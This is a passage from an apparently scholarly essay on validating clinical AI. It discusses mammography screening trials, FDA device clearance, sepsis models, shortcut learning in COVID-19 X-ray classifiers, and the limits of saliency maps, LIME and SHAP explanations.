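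In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), the radiologists saw the software's risk score on the screen from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious spots on the image, each with its own score of up to 98. The radiologists first read the mammogram without these marks and then switched them on. They had instructions to call back any woman in the highest-scoring 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The software did not show why a spot looked suspicious.

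*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening and the radiologists' workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) then reported the main result, adding the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings.

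| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Cancers that appear between screenings tend to have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. The researchers had decided in advance that AI would pass if it led to at most 20% more cancers between screenings. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The top of that range is just under the 1.20 limit, so AI passed. But the range also includes 1, so the trial does not establish that AI makes these cancers less common.

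The rise in sensitivity may also overstate the benefit to patients. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the cancers diagnosed before the next screening. It was 338 of about 420 with AI and 262 of about 355 without. Random assignment should have put roughly equal numbers of women with cancer in each group, so the 65 or so extra cases with AI were probably cancers that had not yet come to light in the control group. Some of those women will have benefited from early treatment, but others may have had tumours that would never have harmed them, and finding such tumours also raises sensitivity. Two findings from Hernström and colleagues are somewhat reassuring. The extra invasive cancers were mainly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and AI did not increase detection of the lowest-grade cancers confined to the ducts. The trial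 did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

This is about the best evidence available for the view that accuracy is enough. A system that gave no reasons helped radiologists find more cancers, with no more false alarms and 44% fewer readings. Other opaque systems may not do as well, because a radiologist can look at a marked spot and judge for herself whether it resembles a tumour, while a sepsis score comes with nothing to look at. The trial also had no group of radiologists who received reasons, so it can't show whether reasons would have helped them further.

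Some evidence suggests that the benefit carries over. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings when Denmark's national programme introduced AI, and that a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study assigned women at random, so other differences may account for part of the gain. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) compares the Swedish trial with two other prospective studies. In a Korean programme where one radiologist reads each mammogram, detection was 13.8% higher with AI. In the other study, AI replaced one of two radiologists, and detection was about the same as before. The review gives a combined figure for all three studies but advises against using it because they were designed to answer different questions. A hospital that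 wants the Swedish result needs to follow the Swedish procedure as well as buy the software.

### New versions and different readers

A pill contains the same compound from year to year, but software companies keep improving their products. The Swedish researchers tested version 1.7 of Transpara. Version 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024, more than a year before Gommers and colleagues published the main result.

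Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran both versions on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations from 2009 to 2018. Radiologists had found 737 cancers in them at the time. The new version gave the top score to 689 of these, up from 642 with the old one. However, 11 cancers fell from the top score to a lower one, including 3 that both radiologists had rated suspicious. Under the Swedish procedure, one radiologist would have read those 11 mammograms instead of two. The new version also gave the top score to 31% of the women whom radiologists had called back unnecessarily, up from 25%. Among the 200 cancers that appeared between screenings, 23 rose to the top score and 24 dropped out of it, so the total with the top score went from 90 to 89.

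Software is in one respect easier to retest than a drug. Larsen and colleagues could run the new version on mammograms up to 15 years old, whereas a new drug must be tested in current patients. But rerunning software on stored images measures only its scores, not how radiologists would act if the new version flagged a different set of cases as suspicious.

That matters because a model affects a patient only when somebody acts on its output, whereas a blood pressure pill lowers blood pressure whatever the doctor thinks of it. Grote complains that London ignores this interplay between clinicians and models. For example, the Copenhagen dispatchers' software recognised cardiac arrests well, but its alerts brought no significant gain. Misuse can also do harm. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) studied recalls of AI devices on the American market and estimated that the risk of recall was about three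 times as high where people had used the device incorrectly. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from no increase to a more than tenfold one.

London has a good answer, because his third condition requires a trial in which clinicians use the software on real patients. Such a trial measures the software and its users together, just as a drug trial includes the people who forget their pills. The result therefore applies to that combination, not to the software alone. Of the 16 radiologists who took part in the first phase of the Swedish trial, 14 had more than five years' experience of breast imaging, and the rules barred anyone with two years or less from reading a mammogram alone. The trial therefore does not show how well the same software would work in a hospital that lets trainees read alone.

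### The trials that most devices never had

London's standard is far from current practice in the United States. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for evidence on every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. According to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices*, they could link only 2.5% of the devices to a registered prospective trial, and 12 devices to posted results. Three devices had studies of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The true numbers may be somewhat higher, because the team found registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries and would have missed any trial that no summary mentions, but even several times as many would be a small share of the devices.

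The cause is mostly the 510(k) route, by which 668 of the 691 devices in the benefit-risk study reached the market. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) points out that this route does not require prospective testing on people. Abulibdeh and colleagues, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, say that clearance shows a device is equivalent to an older one, "not that using it makes patients better off". Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, reported that clinical performance studies were available for 505 of 903 devices when the FDA cleared them. But in the benefit-risk study, more than four in five of the makers whose data collection method was known had used only existing records. Such studies can establish accuracy on past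 patients, and the evidence for Epic's first model also went no further than that.

Some evidence links limited clinical testing to recalls. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that 60 of 950 AI devices had accounted for 182 recalls by November 2024. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was diagnostic or measurement errors. Ren and colleagues found that recalls were more likely when information about the supporting clinical studies was missing. This is a correlation, and companies that test carelessly may also build carelessly, but it is what London would expect.

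Drugs and software don't inherently differ in this way. A black-box model can be tested in a trial, as the Swedish researchers showed, and a maker can bring a fully interpretable scoring rule to market by the same route without one. The shortage of trials therefore doesn't undermine London's standard, but it does weaken any defense of a particular product that relies on the comparison to drugs, because the product, unlike a drug, probably didn't have to pass trials.

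### Should medicine compare models with X-ray machines?

Cinà and colleagues think the comparison with drugs is misguided because medicine already requires different levels of understanding for different tools. Anyone can take a pill, but only specialists may operate a radiography machine, and they have to know something of how it works because it can fail in ways that a trained operator can control. Cinà and colleagues see clinical AI as a complex tool like the radiography machine. They add that using drugs nobody understands is not an ideal to follow. Researchers should try to find out why such drugs work, and developers should build a transparent tool if they can do so without losing too much accuracy.

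A radiography machine is a better comparison than a drug in one important respect, because it produces information that somebody has to interpret. The comparison also suggests that users of AI ought to know what makes its output unreliable. A radiographer learns that movement blurs the picture and metal leaves streaks across it, and a nurse could likewise learn that a sepsis model is unreliable before the first blood count comes back. Epic advises against relying on scores from the second version of its sepsis model during a patient's first hour if that count is missing. At the University of Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the definition of sepsis during that period.

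But the comparison supports explanations less than Cinà and colleagues want it to. The radiographer knows in general how the machine works and when it fails, and no one explains to her why each picture came out as it did. Users of AI could gain equivalent knowledge through training, published limits and regular checks, without a feature attribution for every patient. That knowledge would not, however, have the same theory behind it. Physicists can predict many of an X-ray machine's faults from the way it works, while people mostly find a deep neural network's faults by testing it on the right cases.

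Cinà and colleagues also call the choice between testing and explaining a false dichotomy. They accept that explanations cannot replace trials, and they say that every tool should be thoroughly evaluated by default. Whether a tool also needs explanations, they say, depends on its job. Software that speeds up image reconstruction may need none, while a tool that predicts complications may need them if doctors are expected to judge the reasons behind the risk. London's examples of failed theories do not weaken this position, because Cinà and colleagues do not offer theory as a substitute for trials.

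They also argue that explanations make trials better. Trials are slow and expensive, and most drugs fail in them, so running many on tools whose workings are entirely unknown would be wasteful. An explanation might reveal that a model is clinically implausible before anyone pays for a trial, or identify characteristics that researchers should balance between the two groups. Balancing those characteristics helps mainly in small trials, because random assignment balances large ones fairly well. Rejecting implausible models is sensible for gross errors but risky as a general filter. Surgeons found radical mastectomy plausible, and a model that had discovered something new about a disease might look implausible to the people screening it.

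### What "validated" has to mean

The comparison with drugs holds only if "validated" means that a particular version of a model has been tested with particular staff, on a particular task and in patients similar to those it will be used for. At least one trial should have found that care improves when clinicians use the model, or stays as good with fewer resources, judged by an outcome that doctors and patients would accept as the right one. Transpara 1.7 meets this standard for screening programmes similar to the Swedish one, but Epic's first model never met it.

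No hospital can repeat a trial of 100,000 women for every site and every update. Drug regulators face a similar problem with generic medicines. They generally accept evidence that the generic reaches the same levels in the blood as the original, and do not require a new trial of whether it works. A local accuracy test can serve a similar purpose for a model. If the software is as accurate in a hospital as it was in the trial, and staff use it in the same way, the trial's result is a fair guide to its effect there. The inference is weaker than it is for a generic drug, because staff may react differently to the same alert.

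*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts. The team trained the second version of Epic's model on about 250,000 of the group's past encounters. For almost six months in 2024, the model then scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, but no clinician saw the scores. Across 198,494 encounters, the AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis the team applied. Under the definition used in training, one reasonable threshold caught 82% of cases, and staff would have had to assess about nine flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

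The team also repeated the check that Epic's first model had failed. When they counted only the scores from before a doctor ordered a lactate test, an early step when sepsis is possible, the AUROC under the same definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The model was still informative, but much of its apparent accuracy came from scores recorded after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. A hospital can use these figures to decide whether the alerts are worth the work, but it still doesn't know whether they would save anyone, because a silent test can't measure that.

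A model that is accurate when a hospital adopts it may become less accurate later, so the hospital has to keep measuring. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUROC week by week and found no decline during the test. Monitoring becomes harder once the alerts are switched on. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. If an alert prompts staff to do both, more of the flagged patients will meet the definition, and the model will look more accurate than it is. They found that sepsis rates stayed at their earlier levels after the new version arrived, which suggests that the effect was small there, but they say that no standard solution exists. The surgeons in Véliz and colleagues' example had a similar problem, since each operation destroyed the evidence that it had been unnecessary. To avoid this problem, a hospital needs some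 patients whose care the model did not influence, which it can arrange, for instance, by introducing alerts on some wards before others. When accuracy falls, the hospital cannot tell from the weekly figure alone whether the cause is a new scanner, a change in record-keeping or a different mix of patients.

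## Can looking inside a model reveal dangers that testing misses?

The best-known case for looking inside a model comes from a mid-1990s project that used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Home treatment is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, also safer. Neural networks were the researchers' most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the researchers nevertheless judged the neural networks too risky to use and chose logistic regression.

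### The asthma rule

Another program in the project learned if-then rules, which were less accurate than the networks but easy to read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. Asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017) points out that asthmatics also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatics home because earlier asthmatics had done well in intensive care.

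An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed this. The asthmatics in the test records had also received intensive care and mostly survived, so rating them low-risk would have improved the model's score. A test at another hospital with the same admission practice would have given the same result.

The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern because they had learned from the same kind of records, but nobody found it in them. The researchers knew several ways to remove that pattern, such as retraining without asthmatics. They were more worried about patterns they didn't know of. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might then rate them as safe to send home. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the weight it gave asthma and change it.

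Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's data sets, which recorded 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. They fitted a model of this form:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how many points one input, such as age, adds to or subtracts from the patient's risk. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of inputs. For a patient whose risk is otherwise 10%, one extra point raises it to about 23%, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point. The model had 56 of these terms, few enough for a doctor to review them all. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, a black box made of many decision trees.

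Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, probably for similar reasons, and the 1990s project had noticed neither pattern. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that the team believed the old neural network had also learned the chest pain pattern. Nobody knew to look for it because the rule-learning program had produced no rule about chest pain. Reading a simple model is therefore only a partial check on a complex one trained on the same data.

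### London's reply

London answers that the prediction was correct. Asthmatics who received standard care were less likely to die, and the mistake was to treat their risk with that care as their risk without it. Every patient's recorded outcome reflects the care they received, so the same mistake would affect many other patients. With fuller records of treatment, even a simple model would learn that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. London would use the existing model for other purposes, such as identifying which kinds of patients often die despite standard care and might need more. He and Caruana agree on the facts. In lecture slides, Caruana (2022) called the original model correct for actuarial use and good for health insurers, but said it needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment.

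London is right about where the fault lay, and his point also shows why editing the model's curves can only partly fix it. Experts can delete or redraw a curve only if they notice a problem, and a misleading curve can look plausible. Suppose a disease triples the risk of death in patients left at home but only doubles it in patients who get the usual hospital care. A curve based on the hospital patients would show the raised risk that doctors expect, but it would understate the danger of sending such patients home.

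London's remedy is to use a model only for decisions on which somebody has tested it. That is hard here. Old records can't show what would have happened to asthmatics at home. A trial could, but only if the hospital sent some of them home, and since asthmatics are a minority, the average result might look good even if they did badly. By reading the rule, researchers identified the group in danger before any hospital had acted on the model. A careful researcher could have done this without a model, by asking which patients in the records had received special treatment. But a readable rule drew attention to asthma, and a readable curve drew attention to chest pain twenty years later. The case is a good reason to fit a readable model to the data before a trial, even if the hospital will use a black box. It gives much less reason to show doctors an explanation for each patient.

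### How an audit caught the COVID-19 models

The asthma pattern reflected a real effect of treatment, but shortcuts in medical images often have nothing to do with the patient's health. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists scanner artefacts, imaging protocols and hospital workflows among the sources of these shortcuts.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams published models that seemed to detect the disease accurately on chest X-rays. They had often taken all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models in the same way. Their 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and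 their 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. They then investigated the models in four steps:

1. They tested the models on X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain, and half of the predictive performance disappeared. Simpler models lost as much. The gap also remained when the team counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.
2. They made saliency maps. Some highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, or the marker that shows which side of the body is which.
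3. They trained a separate network to make negative images look positive and the reverse. It changed how cloudy the lungs looked, but often changed the side markers and image borders as well. The COVID-19 models usually assigned the altered images to the opposite class.
4. They edited images by hand. When they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose about a millionfold. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four raised the odds more.

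Testing on X-rays from other hospitals, known as external validation, would have been enough to keep these models out of use. But it would not have shown what was wrong with them, and a model whose shortcuts also work at other hospitals could pass. DeGrave and colleagues found that a network can recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from hospitals that were not in its training data. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, a model can keep some of its accuracy just by recognising men. The team concluded that external validation alone may not catch a model that relies on shortcuts, and that only a minority of their own models' performance came from real signs of disease.

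Even a shortcut that works everywhere can do harm, though a reliabilist could argue otherwise. The doctor already knows the patient's sex, so she counts it twice if she combines her own judgment with an output that depends on it. The shortcut may also stop working, as in Véliz and colleagues' example of the factory that closed.

These models probably endangered few patients. In an article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave said it was safe to assume that clinical use was rare or nonexistent, partly because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. Most developers had published instructions for building their models instead of the models themselves, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, so his team built and examined hundreds of versions to cover the range that the instructions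 allowed. The audit is therefore strong evidence against that way of collecting data, but only indirect evidence about any particular product.

### Shortcuts nobody suspects

DeGrave and Janizek suspected a shortcut before they made any saliency maps, because they knew where the images came from. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked whether explanations would help someone with no such suspicion. They planted shortcuts in X-rays of knees and of hands, which doctors use to judge a child's bone age. In one version they stamped a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. In others they added stripes or blurred the background. They counted a model as defective if adding the planted signal to other images switched its answer to the class linked to that signal more than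 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

Feature attributions for the defective models highlighted the tag when the researchers knew about it and looked at images that contained it. Even then, the attributions did not reliably reveal the blur. When the researchers looked only at images without the planted signal, as a developer who didn't know about it might, none of the methods they tried gave conclusive evidence of a defect. Attributions also produced false alarms, often highlighting the tag for sound models that ignored it.

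Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend various dog-breed classifiers. Among people who had no warning about shortcuts, the median rating for a defective model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds tested. The explanations made people warier, but not enough to reject the model. Among those who had been warned, only people who saw scores for named concepts, such as "stripes", rejected it, with a median of 2. Radiologists might do better with X-rays than this group did with dogs. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the general conclusion, proposing a different way to score explanation methods on the same task and arguing that some may detect unknown shortcuts.

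The Adebayo and DeGrave results are compatible. The COVID-19 shortcuts were mostly visible, and the auditors had good reason to expect them and checked what the maps highlighted by editing images. For shortcuts that are hard to see, auditing the data may work better. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes models called "detectives", each built to pick up one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness. If a detective can separate positive from negative X-rays better than chance, the data contain that shortcut. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, and none in three collections curated by medical professionals. Image sharpness is close to the kind of signal that feature attributions missed in Adebayo and colleagues' blurred images, though somebody still had to think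 of it and build a detective for it.

### Explanations that can turn out wrong

Several recent audits use edited images to test for a suspected flaw. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes models that learned to diagnose fluid around the lungs from data in which the disease tended to go with one X-ray view. If the test set has the same bias, accuracy figures can't reveal that a model relies on the view. The researchers generated a version of each X-ray from the other view and checked whether the diagnosis changed. Under the strongest bias, the change rate was 0.593, and it fell to 0.115 when they added images altered this way to the training data. The method assumes that the image generator changes the view and nothing relevant to the disease, and the researchers concede that real data probably violate the method's assumptions. *RoentMod*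 (2025) describes a tool that adds signs of a chosen disease to a real X-ray. Its images, which radiologists vetted, can show whether a model meant to detect one disease reacts to another.

Both methods require someone to choose what to change. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) instead bases the change on the parts of the image that determine the classifier's answer. The result is a slightly altered image that the classifier puts in another class. In principle this could reveal a shortcut that nobody had thought of, though a person would still have to recognise it as one.

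*From Explainable to Explained AI* (Schirris, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) goes further and redefines an explanation as a description in words of what a model does, from which somebody can predict its output on new images. By this definition, a saliency map is only a measurement. Suppose a classifier was trained on images of cows only in meadows and camels only in deserts. "It distinguishes meadows from deserts" is an explanation, because anyone can use it to predict that the classifier will label a cow in a desert as a camel, and then check.

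Researchers tested an explanation of how a published model estimates risk from microscope images of colorectal cancer. They inferred from its developers' analyses that aggressive tumour features and tumour cells invading fat raise the score, while well-organised tissue and immune cells lower it. They then moved a small window across the images so that one feature at a time came into view. Tumour cells among fat consistently raised the score, as predicted. Immune cells sometimes lowered it but sometimes raised it. Healthy glands often raised it sharply, which contradicted the explanation and suggests that the model may overestimate risk when a sample contains little tumour. An overall accuracy figure would not identify the patients with such samples.

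Schirris and colleagues also scored the explanation. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, described 132 small patches of tissue and used the explanation to guess whether the cancer model had rated each one high or low. The AUROC was 0.62 for all patches and 0.79 for the 29 with the most extreme ratings. A deliberately irrelevant explanation about cows and camels scored 0.55 and 0.60. But a much cruder explanation, that tumour cells raise the score and immune cells lower it, did about as well as the detailed one, at 0.62 and 0.77. The test was small and depended on how well GPT-4o could read tissue, so it could not distinguish a good explanation from a slightly better one. But it could expose a bad one, and few explanations of medical models have been tested that way.

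A finding from inside a network needs the same kind of check. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined the 144 attention heads of an image model, the components that determine which parts of a picture the model uses. In 123 of 200 chest X-rays, one head concentrated on the corner where hospitals print text. When the researchers painted over the text with realistic tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by about half in those images and hardly changed in the rest.

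Muhumuza and Kalenzi then switched off the corresponding head in a model trained to diagnose chest diseases. The diagnosis changed in 10 of the 200 images, no more often in those where the head had concentrated on text. Switching off two more heads doubled the number of changes, but there was still no difference between the groups. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other components carry the same information and that tests of a model's output can miss a dangerous mechanism. The results fit a simpler explanation just as well, that the text had little influence on the diagnosis. Painting over the text showed what the head attends to. The more useful test, which DeGrave and colleagues ran, is to change the text and see whether the diagnosis changes.

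### Auditors and clinicians

Before release, an auditor can compare a model's explanations across thousands of cases and edit images to check a suspicion, whereas a clinician sees one explanation beside one patient's result. Janizek told the Allen School that a model may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that the problems become clear only across many. Some of his team's saliency maps highlighted the lungs, and seeing one of those would have reassured a radiologist even though the model relied largely on shortcuts.

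Some critics of bedside explanations still support using explanations to audit AI systems. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who co-wrote *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, fears that explanations lead doctors to trust wrong advice. But she wants researchers to use them to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*. Babic and colleagues also accept explanations as a source of hypotheses for researchers.

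Cinà and colleagues think clinicians can help with the auditing too, at least when a model uses health records. A glucose level has a clear meaning, whereas a highlighted patch of an image doesn't show what the model detected there. A doctor who sees that a model has treated a worrying result as harmless can report it, and one report may lead developers to a fault that affects many patients. If the explanation was faithful to the model, the asthma pattern would have been easy to catch this way, since most doctors would be surprised to see asthma listed as lowering risk.

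Grote notes that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new places. Instead of auditing a model for shortcuts, he says, developers could train it on larger and more varied data or remove misleading features beforehand. He doubts that either would be enough on its own, because privacy rules keep medical data sets small and there are too many possible shortcuts to remove them all.

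How much an audit can find also depends on the auditor's access. A regulator or hospital can run edited images through a product without seeing its code, but it needs the developer's cooperation to look for shortcuts in the training data or examine the network's components.

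## Do after-the-fact explanations show what the model did?

A doctor with one patient and one result usually can't test an explanation the way an auditor can, so she has to trust that it shows what the model did. Whether it does depends partly on the method used to produce it. Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP, the most common post hoc explanations, each measure a different real property of a model, and often not the one a doctor would assume.

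### Saliency maps

The simplest saliency map shows the gradient, which is how fast the model's score for a disease changes as each pixel changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write it as

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

where x is the image and S is the score. Software calculates this for every pixel and colours the pixels with the largest values. A gradient describes only tiny changes, however. If the score for pneumonia is already near its maximum, a small change to any pixel may hardly alter it, and the gradient can be close to zero even in the part of the lung on which the diagnosis depends. A method called integrated gradients deals with this by adding up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

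Grad-CAM, a popular method for medical images, works on larger regions:

1. The X-ray passes through the network's convolutional layers, which detect patterns. The last of these layers produces a stack of coarse grids, each recording where one learned pattern appears.
2. Software calculates how strongly the score for the chosen disease depends on each grid.
3. It adds the grids together, giving more weight to those that raise the score more.
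4. It enlarges the result to the size of the X-ray and lays it over the picture as a heat map.

*Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* describes the map's use on chest X-rays and notes that the map is a local explanation.

### LIME

LIME produces a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box for cases close to one patient. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

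1. Divide the case into parts that a person can understand, such as the words of a note or patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies by removing parts at random.
3. Run the black box on every copy and record its outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. Fit a short weighted sum to the outputs, with a limit on the number of terms. The numbers in that sum are the explanation.

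Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate LIME with a model that predicts a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. They expected a doctor to compare this list with what she knows about flu and decide whether to trust the prediction.

Ribeiro and colleagues also described where LIME fails. If the model behaves irregularly even for patients very similar to the one being explained, no short sum can match it. LIME may also test the wrong kind of parts. For example, a model that labels sepia photographs "retro" responds to the tint of the whole picture, so removing patches cannot explain the label. The team suggested measuring how well the sum fits the altered copies and showing users the result. They considered LIME fairly robust to the random choice of copies, but *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*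 (2026) warns that small changes in the sampling can produce different explanations for the same patient.

### SHAP

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as players and the prediction as the winnings. They start from the average prediction for all patients, the base value, and reveal the patient's inputs one at a time. Each input moves the expected prediction up or down. The size of the move can depend on which inputs are already known, so SHAP averages it over every possible order:

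φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the credit that input i receives, F is the full set of inputs, and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i. f(S) is the model's average prediction for patients who share this patient's values for the inputs in S. The factorials give the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

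The credits add up to the difference between the prediction for the patient and the base value, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They proved that only one way of dividing the credit has this property and two others: a missing input gets no credit, and an input never loses credit when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

Exact calculation is impractical for most complex models. Thirty inputs have more than a billion subsets, and calculating f(S) requires knowing how the inputs vary together. A common shortcut samples some of the subsets and fills in the unknown inputs with other patients' values. This treats the inputs as independent, which they seldom are in medicine. The shortcut can combine one patient's pregnancy with another's age of 80, and the average then includes the model's output for that impossible patient.

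### Two scores with the same explanation

Even an exact SHAP calculation can fail to show how a model works. Suppose half of all patients have a fever, half have a cough, and the two are independent. Score A is 1 if a patient has both findings and 0 otherwise. Score B starts at −0.5 and adds 0.75 for each finding.

For a patient with both a fever and a cough, revealing the fever first raises the expected score under A from 0.25 to 0.5, and revealing the cough then raises it to 1. In the reverse order, revealing the fever raises the score by 0.5 instead of 0.25. The fever's credit is the average of its two rises, (0.25 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.375, and the cough gets the same. Under B, a fever adds 0.75, but the average patient's score already includes half of that, so the credit is again 0.375.

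| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all patients | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Patient with both findings | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP credit for each finding in that patient | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Score if one finding is removed | 0 | 0.25 |
| SHAP credit for fever in a patient with fever only | 0.125 | 0.375 |

If the fever went away, the score would drop to 0 under A and to 0.25 under B, although a doctor who sees a credit of 0.375 for fever might expect 0.625. SHAP's arithmetic is correct, but it compares this patient with the average patient, whereas the doctor is thinking of the same patient without a fever. Under A, SHAP also splits the credit between two findings when the effect needs both.

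An auditor who saw explanations for many patients could tell the scores apart, because they differ for a patient who has only a fever. A doctor with one patient could not, but it would help her to see that patient compared with one who has neither finding, because each finding would then get a credit of 0.5 under A and 0.75 under B.

LIME would also distinguish the scores, but its result for A depends on a setting. If all four combinations of findings count equally, each finding gets 0.5. That figure approaches 1 as LIME gives more weight to copies close to the patient. So two methods, or one method with different settings, can give different numbers for the same output without either number being wrong.

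### The case against explaining one patient's result

Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that, for decisions about individual patients, current methods of after-the-fact explanation were unlikely to achieve the goals advocates had for them, which were to win health workers' trust, make decisions transparent and reduce bias. They recommended rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct way to achieve these goals.

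Babic and colleagues object that a post hoc explanation is a rationale that an algorithm produces after the prediction, and that it may have no causal connection with the prediction. They call its apparent benefit "fool's gold" because users gain "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the model better. They also warn that changing a few pixels may produce a very different explanation, for reasons that even experts cannot see. They add that when a model makes a mistake, an approximate explanation may mislead investigators, especially if the product combines several black boxes that each need their own explanation.

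Rudin argues that a perfectly faithful explanation could replace the black box. If an explanation agrees with the model only 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know whether this patient is in that 10%. Even complete agreement would not be enough, because an explanation can match a model's outputs while using different inputs. In Rudin's example from criminal justice, a model might predict rearrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data she has seen, so a rule that mentions race could imitate the model fairly well, although the model never uses race. She would call such rules "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

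Her logic is sound for an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model, but most explanations of one patient's result are meant to do less. LIME has to match the model only for cases similar to that patient's, and an exact SHAP value correctly answers a narrow question. A description like "This model ignores hair colour" can be true even though it leaves out nearly everything about the model. Babic and colleagues' criticism that such explanations are rationalisations is also more convincing for a surrogate than for a gradient, which software calculates from the model's own weights. Researchers can measure how badly a particular method misleads.

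### Heat maps of untrained networks

Rudin shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog. One marks the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", but they look essentially the same. Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, so readers don't see that a wrong label would have looked just as well supported.

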